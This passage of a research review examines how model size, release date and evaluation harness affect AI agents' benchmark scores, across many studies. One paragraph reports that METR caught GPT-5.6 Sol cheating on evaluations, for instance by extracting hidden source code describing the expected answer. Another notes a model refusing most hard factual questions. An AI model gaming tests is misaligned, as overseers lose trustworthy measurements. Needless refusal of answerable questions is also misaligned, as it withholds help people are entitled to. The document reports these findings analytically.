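The largest model did much better than the others in both languages when the models had tools, but size made almost no difference without them, because the questions depend on events that happened after the models were trained. The largest model's advantage must therefore come mainly from searching, reading and combining what it found. This makes *EvoBrowseComp* cleaner evidence about size and tool use than benchmarks whose answers a large model might have memorized.

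Most of the improvement came between the 122B and 397B models, and in English the 122B model did no better than the 35B model. The 397B model scored about 16 points higher than the dense 27B model in each language, even though it uses fewer parameters per token. As in the AgentFounder experiment, total parameter count appears to matter more than the number used per token, although the models' designs also differ.

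In the same results, Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, scored 16.5% in English with tools, well below the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 2026. In Chinese, the two scored nearly the same, at 17.5% and 18.6%.

### Release date

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of release date in *SkillForgeBench*, comparing eight models on 842 professional tasks in the same harness. They built each task from a different "skill", a set of written instructions for an agent on how to do a particular kind of work. A language model graded the results against a list of requirements, some about the finished work and others about how the agent did it, such as whether it checked its changes.

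Li and colleagues measured the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which an agent meets every listed requirement, and calculated its correlation with release date. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 would mean that scores rose in a perfectly straight line over time.

| What the all-pass rate covers | Correlation with release date | Average rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work, agent has the skill | 0.54 | 1.8 points |
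| Finished work, agent lacks the skill | 0.50 | 1.0 points |
| Way of working, agent has the skill | 0.57 | 2.1 points |

Release date accounts for only about 25% to 33% of the variation, based on the squares of these correlations. None of the three correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.71 with eight models. When Li and colleagues gave partial credit for each requirement, all three correlations exceeded 0.68, a stronger pattern but still based on only eight models.

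Release date is also confounded with size here. The oldest model, Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, is in Anthropic's smallest tier and had the lowest all-pass rate on finished work with the skill, 12.6%. Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's higher tier and a later generation, had the highest, 40.9%. Separating the two effects requires a statistical model that includes both. Li and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models because they had used GPT-5.5 to create the tasks and feared that this would favour related models.

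The instructions helped strong models more than weak ones. Access to the skill raised the all-pass rate by 19.2 points for Opus 4.8 and by 5.8 for Haiku 4.5. Partial credit rose more evenly, by five to seven points for every model. With the instructions, weaker models met a few more requirements but seldom met all of them.

Release date made a larger difference in a study of robots. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of robot arms. The model writes Python code to read camera images and the arm's position and to move the arm, then checks the result before deciding what to do next. The harness has no ready-made routine for grasping an object, so the model has to work out how to do that itself.

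Bagherieh and colleagues at Apple tested 13 models in this harness on 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 51.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 35.2%. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's top-tier model in November 2025, and less than a year later a model from the company's smallest tier scored 16 points higher. The two Opus models differ by about 48 points, more than the 31 points between Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. With 1,200 attempts per model, chance can't explain differences this large.

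Robot control depends heavily on judging distances and shapes in images, so these figures may not apply to office work. Size didn't determine the ranking even among the open-weight models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came first among them with 64.9%, ahead of Kimi-K3, which has 2,800B parameters.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the longest record of progress over time. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes about half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so a model with a five-hour horizon can itself take much less or more than five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models released since 2019. Most of the tasks are software tasks that the agent completes by running commands and editing files.

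In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series and every 130.8 days since 2023. At the faster rate, the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year. Individual measurements are much less precise than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later and which had a horizon of about 12 hours. The test had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the improvement could have been slight or more than tenfold.

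Newer models have also been harder to score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs, so there was no single reliable figure to add to the trend.

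METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The trend continues on work a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker when the work requires judgment. Models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the time horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months and GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week.

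This is strong evidence that the best agents improve with time. It is weaker evidence about any particular new model, because METR concentrates on leading models and skips some releases. A cheap model released this month could fall far below the trend without changing it. Date and score look more closely related in METR's series than in *SkillForgeBench*, partly because METR focuses on leading models and partly because its series covers seven years rather than less than one.

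### How the harness changes the comparison

Running every model in the same harness removes one source of unfairness, but the results still depend on the harness chosen. In the robot study, Bagherieh and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on 30 tasks that another team had already used to test it in a harness called Astranomy. The model succeeded in 84.7% of attempts in their own harness, compared with 25.3% in Astranomy, where it has to choose one small movement at a time and can't run code.

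Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than any change to the harness. That is true of most changes they made to their own harness, but scores differed more between the two harnesses (59 points) than between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 (48 points). Readers who compare published scores from different teams could therefore easily mistake a better harness for a better model.

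A harness can also help some models and hurt others. Bagherieh and colleagues added routines that plan and carry out grasps for the model. The six weakest models all improved, by up to 17.6 points, while the four strongest all got worse, by up to 7.5. The routines grasped better than the weak models could, but they hid mistakes that the strong models would have corrected.

Taking information away instead widened the gap between the two models from 31 percentage points to 65. With only ordinary camera images, and no depth measurements, camera calibration or tools for analysing the scene, Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 75.8% of attempts, while Haiku 5.5 fell to 10.7%.

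A limit on tool calls can make a newer model look worse than an older one. In *EvoBrowseComp*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 16.5% in English, while the older DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 23.0%. Wang and colleagues found that the V4 models often exceeded the limit of 40 calls. The smaller V4-Flash, which also scored 16.5%, exceeded it on about three-quarters of the English questions. At a lower reasoning setting, V4-Flash exceeded the limit less often and scored 34.5% in English, compared with 23.0% for V3.2. In Chinese it still scored lower than V3.2, with 24.8% against 30.5%, perhaps partly because Wang and colleagues had used V3.2 to write the questions.

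Tests also use different graders, which can change the scores. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li and colleagues had a second language model regrade 50 tasks for three agents. The ranking stayed the same, but Opus 4.8's all-pass rate on finished work with the skill fell from 52% to 30%. Scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly, even if the measures have the same name.

Public leaderboards often rank results from different setups together. BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard that Patil and colleagues introduced, labels each entry "FC" or "Prompt". In an FC entry, the model uses its developer's built-in format for tool calls, while in a Prompt entry, both the tool descriptions and the model's calls are ordinary text. A model's rank could change because of this choice alone.

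LLM Reference, a website that copies benchmark results, has entries from the version of BFCL last updated on April 12, 2026. Grok 4.1 Fast has an overall accuracy of 69.57% with reasoning on and 58.29% with it off. Both are FC entries, so the 11-point difference comes from the reasoning setting rather than the method of calling tools. The overall figure also averages very different abilities. With reasoning on, Grok scored 82.50% on web search and 53.98% on memory, so weighting the categories differently could change its rank.

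The copied list also mixes setups. Its seventh entry, OpenAI's o3, used Prompt mode, and its sixth does not include the harness or who ran the test. Anyone plotting these scores against size or release date would first have to choose one entry per model, and that choice could move a model's score by more than the gap between neighbouring models.

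## Separating the effect of size from the effect of date

A new model usually differs from its developer's previous one in several ways. It may be larger, and it has probably been trained on more data and with newer methods. If it scores higher, plotting scores against release date alone or size alone makes the whole gain look like the effect of that one variable.

*CoworkerBench* (2026) tested agents on office work and found that newer closed models generally scored higher. Across eleven of them, the rank correlation between release date and score was 0.90 (1 would mean that every newer model beat every older one). OpenAI's latest model passed 47.8 percentage points more of the tasks than its earliest. The date trend alone doesn't show why scores rose. The closed models may have grown, had better training, or both, but their sizes are secret. Six open-weight models passed between 13.7% and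 32.3% of the tasks, with no trend over time. One of them, Kimi-K3, passed only 18.3% despite having 2,800B parameters and a release date of July 2026.

### A regression with both variables

The usual way to separate two causes that move together is to put both into one equation:

score = b0 + b1 × log10(parameters) + b2 × months

Parameters are in billions, and months are counted from a chosen start date. The constant b0 is the predicted score of a 1B model released on that date. The size coefficient, b1, is the number of points a tenfold increase in parameters adds among models released at the same time, so a doubling adds about 0.3 × b1. The date coefficient, b2, is the number of points each later month of release adds among models of the same size.

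Leaving size out can make date look important when it isn't. Suppose b1 is 15 points, b2 is zero, and the size of new models increases tenfold over two years. A chart of score against date would then rise by 7.5 points a year, all of it due to size.

Fitting the equation requires models of similar size from different dates, and models of different sizes from the same date. If every new model were also larger, no calculation could separate the two effects. The models must also have published sizes, which excludes most closed models. The sample must be fairly large too, and the nine models in TAE-Bench's size regression would be too few to add a second variable with any confidence. Even a good estimate of b2 doesn't explain what improved.

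Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation of this kind to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They added the developer as a third variable and replaced parameters with training compute, which they estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A tenfold increase in compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

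Progress shared across all developers over time accounted for only 3% to 10% of the variation in scores, depending on which models were included. Compute accounted for 32% in the full sample, and the developer for 14% to 34%. Time still mattered, since models from the last part of the period needed about 7.5 times less compute than those from the first part to reach the same score. But compute varied far more than that across the models, by a factor of about 1,300 between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so date explained little of the overall spread. A buyer would therefore learn more from release dates when comparing two models of the same size than when comparing models of very different sizes.

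Even then, much would remain unexplained. After Mertens and colleagues controlled for compute, period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would still have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Their equation also can't isolate the effect of parameter count, because it treats a tenfold increase in training text the same as a tenfold increase in parameters.

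### The Densing Law

Another approach is to estimate how large an older kind of model would have to be to match a newer one. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained reference models of a single design, with between 5 million and 0.8 billion parameters, and estimated how prediction errors on benchmark answers fall as the reference model grows. These models score near chance on the benchmarks, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to estimate the score that corresponds to each level of error. Combining the two estimates gives a reference model's expected score as a function of its size.

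The curve then gives each model's effective size, which is the size at which the reference model would match that model's score. Capability density is effective size divided by actual size. MiniCPM-3-4B, for example, had a density of about 3, so it scored like a reference model with roughly 12 billion parameters.

Among 29 open-weight models, the highest density reached so far doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend the researchers call the Densing Law. They later estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months using 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*.

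If density doubled every 3.5 months, it would rise 10.8-fold in a year. A model with about 6.5B parameters (70B ÷ 10.8) could then do what had needed 70B a year earlier. With a doubling time of 3.3 months, the figure is about 5.6B. Xiao and colleagues report that MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with about a third of the parameters.

The law describes the densest model available at each date, so any particular new 6.5B model may fall short of it. Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open-weight models of its time but had a lower density than some much smaller ones.

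The law is also a poor guide to agents, because none of the tests involved tools. They were MMLU (academic subjects), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programs). The 29 models were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Developers do much of their tool-use training at that later stage, so the law leaves out a large part of what makes a model a good agent. Some of the trend may still apply to agents. Agostino and D'Souza found a correlation of about 0.8 between their models' scores on MMLU and on agent tasks, though larger models tend to do better on both.

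Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better training data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) object in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the law counts parameters, so developers could raise density just by using more compute to train small models. The 7.5-fold reduction in compute that Mertens and colleagues found means that compute efficiency doubled about every seven months, half as fast as density doubles under the Densing Law. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other tracks the record holders, but some of the apparent gain in efficiency probably came from longer training. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that some developers had trained their models on material resembling the tests.

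### Factual recall at a fixed size

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) applied the two-variable equation to facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. The models had to answer 1,400 questions from memory, in seven levels of obscurity. Some questions ask when a museum or university opened, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work.

For 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). If the Densing Law applied to these questions, a release date 3.5 months later would raise scores as much as a doubling in size, by about 4.5 points, or 1.29 points a month.

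Dividing a year's gain by the size coefficient suggests that a model recalled facts as well as a 27% larger model released a year earlier. At the top of the interval, the older model would be 84% larger. Under the Densing Law, it would be more than ten times as large. These results are therefore consistent with a slow improvement in factual recall, but not with one nearly as fast as the law predicts.

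Li produced the first version of the study in about four days, with coding agents and no outside review. Sturb and LawrenceC reran it and found that the scoring code contradicted the paper and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from about 9,700B parameters to 1,500B, so the study's estimates for closed models deserve little weight. The date result held up much better, with the estimated effect staying close to zero when Sturb and LawrenceC accounted for developer and model family, changed the scoring, or dropped the models Li had used to sort questions by difficulty. The figures above come from Li's revised version, which uses simpler scoring and removes 89 questions.

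Refusals remain a weakness, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. On one of the harder levels, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Both are closed models and so weren't among the 100, but if newer open-weight models also refuse more often than older ones, their scores may understate their knowledge.

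### Whether procedures compress and facts do not

Li attributes the two trends to a difference between procedures and facts. A procedure, such as subtracting excluded items before applying a spending limit, works for every expense claim, and better training can teach it to a smaller model. A fact such as the year a particular bridge opened can't be derived from other knowledge, so a model has to store it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated from controlled experiments that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, a 70B model could store about 17.5 gigabytes of facts and a 6.5B model about 1.6. After a year of progress, the smaller model might match the larger one's reasoning, but it couldn't store everything known by a 70B model filled to capacity.

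If this is right, b2 should be near zero on purely factual tests and higher on tests that require more reasoning. Li checked this with scores that developers had published for open-weight models:

| Test | Content | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 30 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Similar subjects, with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 points |
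| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 points |

The order fits the explanation, but only ten models have scores on SimpleQA, the only purely factual test of the four. Developers also choose which scores to publish, and they may train for tests that attract attention. Some of the rise on GPQA Diamond could come from these choices rather than from a general gain in reasoning.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters under nine compute budgets. Within each budget, the larger the model, the less text they trained it on. A larger model helped more with factual questions, and more text helped more with programming. The difference persisted when they matched the share of relevant text in the training data, although they tested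 this only at the smallest budget. This result fits the recent history of small models, which developers have trained on far more text than before. That should help their programming more than their recall of facts.

Mertens and colleagues found a similar difference when they repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on the broader MMLU-Pro.

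Closed models fit the pattern less well. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship model OpenAI released eleven weeks earlier. Luna scored higher on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work and lower on academic knowledge, as the explanation predicts. But it also scored lower on advanced mathematics, which depends heavily on procedure. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, so the comparison can't show how much models improved at a fixed size.

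Even if b2 is positive for procedures, b1 may also be nonzero. The Qwen3.5 results in *EvoBrowseComp* suggest that, within one generation, size can help with searching and combining evidence as well as with recall. Most likely, progress over time has raised procedural skill at every size but added little to the facts that a model of a given size can hold. None of these studies fitted the two-variable equation to agent tasks, so how fast tool use improves at a fixed size is still unknown.

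### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, makes the strongest case that buyers pay too much attention to size. It defines a small model as one that runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Its central claim is that "capability — not the parameter count — is the binding constraint".

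The paper argues that most of an agent's calls to its model involve narrow, repetitive work, such as extracting a value or filling in a tool's arguments, and use little of a large model's general ability. These calls need output in the right format every time, and a company can fine-tune a small model for one format in a few GPU-hours. The paper estimates that a 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one of 70B to 175B. It recommends mixed systems, in which small models do most of the work and call on a large one only when a task needs broader reasoning.

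As evidence, the paper cites xLAM-2-8B, a model Salesforce trained for tool calling, which outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at it. It also cites SmolLM2, a family of models with up to 1.7B parameters that matched 70B models from two years earlier. These examples show that training and progress over time can outweigh size, but not that size has stopped mattering among models with the same date and training.

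The paper considers the objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation. It answers that a company can fine-tune the small model, give it more time to reason, and break the work into simple steps. Each answer has a weakness. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3 on the same examples, the larger ones still performed better. Extra reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never stored. Breaking a task into steps correctly is itself difficult. For this reason, *AgentFloor* (2026), a benchmark that arranges tool-use tasks in tiers of difficulty, supports the mixed design, with small open-weight models for the lower tiers and a frontier model for long plans with constraints that persist throughout.

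The more basic reply is that a smaller model may store fewer facts. If the Densing Law holds for procedures but not for facts, a company that replaces a 70B model with a newer 6.5B one may lose much of the knowledge while keeping the skill. This would hardly matter in the expense audit, because every fact the agent needs is in a file. It would matter more if the agent had to know that a tax rule existed before it could apply it.

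### How far retrieval can replace stored facts

An agent with a search tool doesn't need to remember everything. The position paper cites RETRO, a 7.5B-parameter model that looks up passages in a large text database and predicted text about as well as the 175B-parameter GPT-3. Toolformer, a 6.7B-parameter model, beat GPT-3 on some tasks by calling tools. Both results are several years old, and neither involved professional work.

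In the more recent *EvoBrowseComp*, retrieval supplied nearly all the facts, but the largest Qwen3.5 model still did best. A larger model may be better at searching, or its broader knowledge may help it think of useful queries and recognise a poor source. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for a small model with a good database.

In specialised fields, retrieval can most easily replace a model's memory for facts that a professional would look up anyway, such as the text of a statute or a drug's dosage table. The retrieved version may be more current, and these are also the facts that the model is least likely to have stored. Li found that recall depends on how often text states the particular fact, which can be much less often than it mentions the subject. For prominent subjects, the models gave the right name 73% of the time but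 the right founding year only 47%. Similarly, a model may know a law's name and purpose but not its filing deadline.

An agent may fail to search when it needs to. Models gave wrong answers, instead of declining, to 37% to 47% of questions about founding years, compared with under 1% of questions about capital cities. A wrong year can easily look plausible, and so can a wrong dose, deadline or tax threshold. A company that uses a small model for such work would therefore be wise to make it look up every figure.

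Retrieval helps least when the agent doesn't know what to look for. A lawyer who has never heard of an exception to a rule wouldn't search for it by name, though they might find it by reading widely around the rule. Small models don't know what to look for more often than large ones. Medical benchmarks with models of several sizes can test more directly how much this hurts performance.

### Total or active parameters

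All these estimates depend on what counts as a model's size. For a mixture-of-experts model, either the total or the active parameter count seems to be the better measure, depending on the task.

Total parameter count predicts factual recall better than active parameter count does. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, the total count accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and the active count for 41%. This makes sense if a model spreads its facts across all its experts, including those that aren't used for a given token. But these percentages overstate the gap. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most of the active counts fall between about 10B and 40B, and a variable with such a narrow range can't explain much of the variation in scores. Using the first version of the study, they found that estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters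 and 1.69 for active ones, which is a much smaller difference.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, tested this by training models with a fixed number of active parameters and adding experts, which raises only the total. Memory for facts kept improving, while reasoning levelled off. A mixture-of-experts model roughly matched a dense model with the same total on questions about world knowledge, but did worse on mathematics and common sense, where raising the active count helped more. They also proved that a simplified one-layer model cannot solve some problems about connections in a graph, however many experts it has, unless it is wide enough.

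These were small models trained on only 65 billion tokens, and later results with agents don't follow the same division. The dense 27B Qwen3.5 model did much worse at web research than the 397B one, even though it has more active parameters. It should have done better if web research were mainly reasoning. Web research may depend more on background knowledge than it appears to, or the larger model may have benefited from differences in training. In either case, the active parameter count alone is a poor measure of an agent's size.

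How size is measured can even change the apparent rate of progress. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Qwen3.5-27B matched or beat the older Qwen3-235B. The newer model is almost nine times smaller in total parameters, so the result looks like an example of the Densing Law on an agent task. But it has slightly more active parameters, 27B against 22B, so by that measure it had no size disadvantage.

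## Experiments in which larger models do worse

In Agostino and D'Souza's results, scores sometimes dropped from one model size to the next, but chance could explain each drop. Inverse scaling is the stronger claim that larger models do systematically worse than smaller ones on some task. In U-shaped scaling, scores fall as models grow, then recover in the largest ones.

The terms "inverse scaling" and "U-shaped scaling" come from work on earlier models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which found 11 tasks on which larger models did worse, such as copying a sentence without correcting its typo. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports retests of those tasks on models of up to 540B parameters, about twice the largest size in the contest. Performance on six of the tasks fell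 and then rose again as models grew, and on only four did it keep falling.

A larger model may do worse because it lacks an ability that a smaller one has, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. A buyer needs to know which, because a better prompt can fix only the second problem.

### A game with an optional tool

*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether a model will discover for itself that it can make a tool, whereas most tests of tool use give the agent a tool and describe what it does. The model plays a text game in which it must open all nine, ten or eleven locked doors in a vault within a limited number of actions.

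Each time the model examines a door, a key and a shard drop. The key is to a random door, so the model may already have it, and the shard is one of two to four types. The model can keep examining doors until it has every key, which the researchers call grinding. It can also combine shards, and one particular pair makes a machine that produces the key to any door the model uses it on. The instructions say that the model can combine objects but don't mention the machine.

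With ten doors, grinding takes about 39 actions on average and the limit is 47, so a model that only grinds will fail about one game in five. Building and using the machine takes at most about 24 actions on average with two types of shard, and 32 with four. A player who knew the rules would build the machine, and one who didn't could still test a pair of shards in one action.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split the success rate, S, into parts. Curiosity (C) is the share of games in which the model at some point holds both of the right shards. Recognition (R) is the share of those games in which it builds the machine, and efficiency (E) is the share of games with a machine that it wins. The last part, G, is the share of all games that it wins without the machine. The parts fit together exactly:

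S = C × R × E + G

The product C × R × E is the share of games won with the machine, since a model must hold the shards before it can build and must build before it can win that way. Here is the calculation for two models that each play 100 games, with invented numbers:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the right shards | 80 games (C = 0.80) | 90 games (C = 0.90) |
| Builds the machine | 60 of those 80 (R = 0.75) | 45 of those 90 (R = 0.50) |
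| Wins with the machine | 45 of those 60 (E = 0.75) | 36 of those 45 (E = 0.80) |
| Wins without the machine | 10 games (G = 0.10) | 40 games (G = 0.40) |
| Overall success | 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 | 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76 |

The larger model wins more often although it builds less often. A benchmark that reported only S would show an ordinary improvement with size.

The real results followed the same pattern. Across three Claude models and three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 180 games each, overall success, curiosity and efficiency generally rose with size, but recognition fell. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, and the 27B Qwen model built it less often than the 4B one. In a harder version that required two stages of building, Sonnet and Opus did much worse than Haiku at the first stage.

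This is weak evidence for a trend. The larger Claude models were also newer, so something other than size may have changed their behaviour. The researchers also ran the 2B Qwen3.5 model and three Qwen2.5 models of up to 72B, but left them out of the charts because they so rarely built the machine. So within Qwen3.5, building the machine seems to become more common from 2B to 4B, then less common at larger sizes.

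The names of the objects also had a large effect. In a trial of 40 games per naming scheme, Opus won 26 when the objects were named with single letters. It won none with random strings, because it lost track of what it was holding. With made-up words it won 24, but it also invented rules and objects that the game didn't have.

### Long division with unlabelled tools

The second experiment had no shards or keys. The model had to divide a number of 8 to 16 digits by a number half as long. It was given 4 to 20 tools with random one-letter names and the same description, which was only that a call might or might not help. One tool would return the answer, and the rest would return "no result". Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen models, from 0.5B to 32B, with any separate reasoning mode switched off.

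Every tool returned "no result" during a run. The researchers then treated each tool in turn as the working one and counted how often the model would have found it. The recognition score is therefore roughly the share of tools that a model tried before answering, which reflects how readily the model explores rather than its insight into what a tool does.

| Qwen3.5 model | Tool calls per run | Recognition | Recognition when told that one tool works |
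|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 4B | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 27B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

In Qwen3.5, recognition fell steadily as model size increased, while overall success rose from 46% at 2B to 88% at 27B. In the two older generations, recognition peaked at a medium size (3B in Qwen2.5 and 8B in Qwen3) and was low in the largest models.

The last column comes from a second round, in which the prompt added that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, without saying which. With this hint, the 27B model made 5.6 calls per run, up from 0.2. Recognition also rose from 0.15 to 0.89 in the 32B Qwen2.5 model and from 0.06 to 0.85 in the 32B Qwen3 model, so these models could search for a tool. The Qwen3.5 scores became U-shaped, with the 9B model lowest. It still made no tool call in 80 of its 180 runs.

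The 27B model had good reason to ignore the tools in the first round. It solved 157 of the 180 problems without them, the prompt told it to be economical, and it had no indication that the tools were useful. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an agent auditing expenses, because its harness describes every tool.

### Why larger models might try fewer tools

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suggest that capable models can solve problems without tools that weaker models need tools to solve. That fits Qwen3.5, whose 2B model solved only 35 of the 180 problems without tools. It fits the older generations less well, since the 32B Qwen3 model solved none of the problems without tools and still seldom tried using them. The researchers attribute this kind of failure to overconfidence, but they didn't measure the models' confidence or try to change it.

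A more direct test comes from Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They first had each model attempt 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator. If a model got a problem wrong even once, they counted it as one for which that model needed the calculator. Then they offered the calculator and recorded whether the model used it. Their counts give these rates:

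| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Used it when needed | Used it when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 834 | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 578 | 76% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,085 | 25% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,623 | 26% | 14% |

The smaller Llama model used the calculator more than the larger one, on 28% of all problems against 19%, but the smaller Qwen model used it less, on 18% against 49%. If weaker models turned to tools out of necessity, the smaller model would use the calculator more in both families. The 3B Llama model, the weakest of the four, was also less likely to use the calculator when it needed it than when it didn't. A model counts as needing the calculator even on problems it gets right nine times out of ten, but that can't explain why the two families show opposite patterns.

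Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and these could often predict whether a problem needed the calculator. Most mismatches between need and use occurred when a model answered directly although its activations indicated that it needed the calculator, or used the calculator although they indicated that it didn't.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the original explanation. On easy school maths questions, which the models could usually answer unaided, frontier models averaged 0.53 tool calls and ordinary open-weight models 0.86. But the frontier models made hardly more calls on the hard questions (0.58), so they weren't adjusting their tool use much to what they could do unaided. Size had no consistent effect. On the easy questions, Qwen3 made fewer calls at 32B than at 8B, while Qwen2.5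 made more at 32B than at 7B.

Training had a clearer effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made models call tools increasingly often during training. When Zeng and colleagues also rewarded models for using tools sparingly, a 32B model made 61% fewer calls with no loss of accuracy. A model that can solve a problem without a tool can safely skip it, but training and the prompt seem to have more influence on whether it does.

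### Telling large models to be brief

Larger models may also do worse because they write too much, according to *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026). The study didn't test tool use, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5B to 405B parameters, on 1,485 questions from standard tests of maths, reading, science and common sense. On 115 questions, models with up to 10B parameters did better than models with at least 70B, by an average of 28.4 percentage points. The large models did better on 715 questions.

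Hakim then gave the 115 questions to three small and four large models with three different prompts. The brief prompt asked for answers of under 50 words to maths questions, ten words or fewer to reading questions, and a letter with one sentence of explanation to multiple-choice questions.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
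| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

With the brief prompt, the large models moved ahead by 7.7 points on the maths questions and 15.9 on those from MMLU's science subjects.

Hakim chose the questions after seeing the scores, which almost certainly inflates the 28.4-point gap. The study's text counts 11 large models and 10 small ones, but its list has only four models with at least 70B parameters, all Llama 3, and 19 with up to 10B. If all 23 were equally good, each with an independent 70% chance of answering any question correctly, the small models would still lead by more than five points (Hakim's cutoff) on about 38% of questions by luck. Their average lead on those questions would be about 26 points, or about 20 with the text's counts. Some of the 115 reversals may well be real, but the size of the gap is poor evidence for them. Hakim could have picked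 the questions using half of the models and measured the gap on the other half.

The same problem affects the prompt experiment, which used questions that the large models had tended to get wrong with the ordinary prompt. Almost any rewording would change which questions they got wrong, and on this selection that would look like an improvement. Hakim didn't try the brief prompt on the other 1,370 questions. Hakim does acknowledge choosing the four large models partly because they tend to ramble, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

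In multiple choice, the brief prompt also changed the instructions on answer format. The ordinary prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one included an instruction to reply with a letter. The scoring software marked a response wrong if it found no clear choice, so some of the gain may have come from clearer formatting. In the reading test, where the ordinary prompt already included an instruction to answer only yes or no, the brief prompt didn't narrow the gap (23.5 points with the ordinary prompt, 24.3 with the brief one). The maths results are the best evidence that brevity itself helped, but only 13 of the 115 questions were maths.

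### How common reversals are

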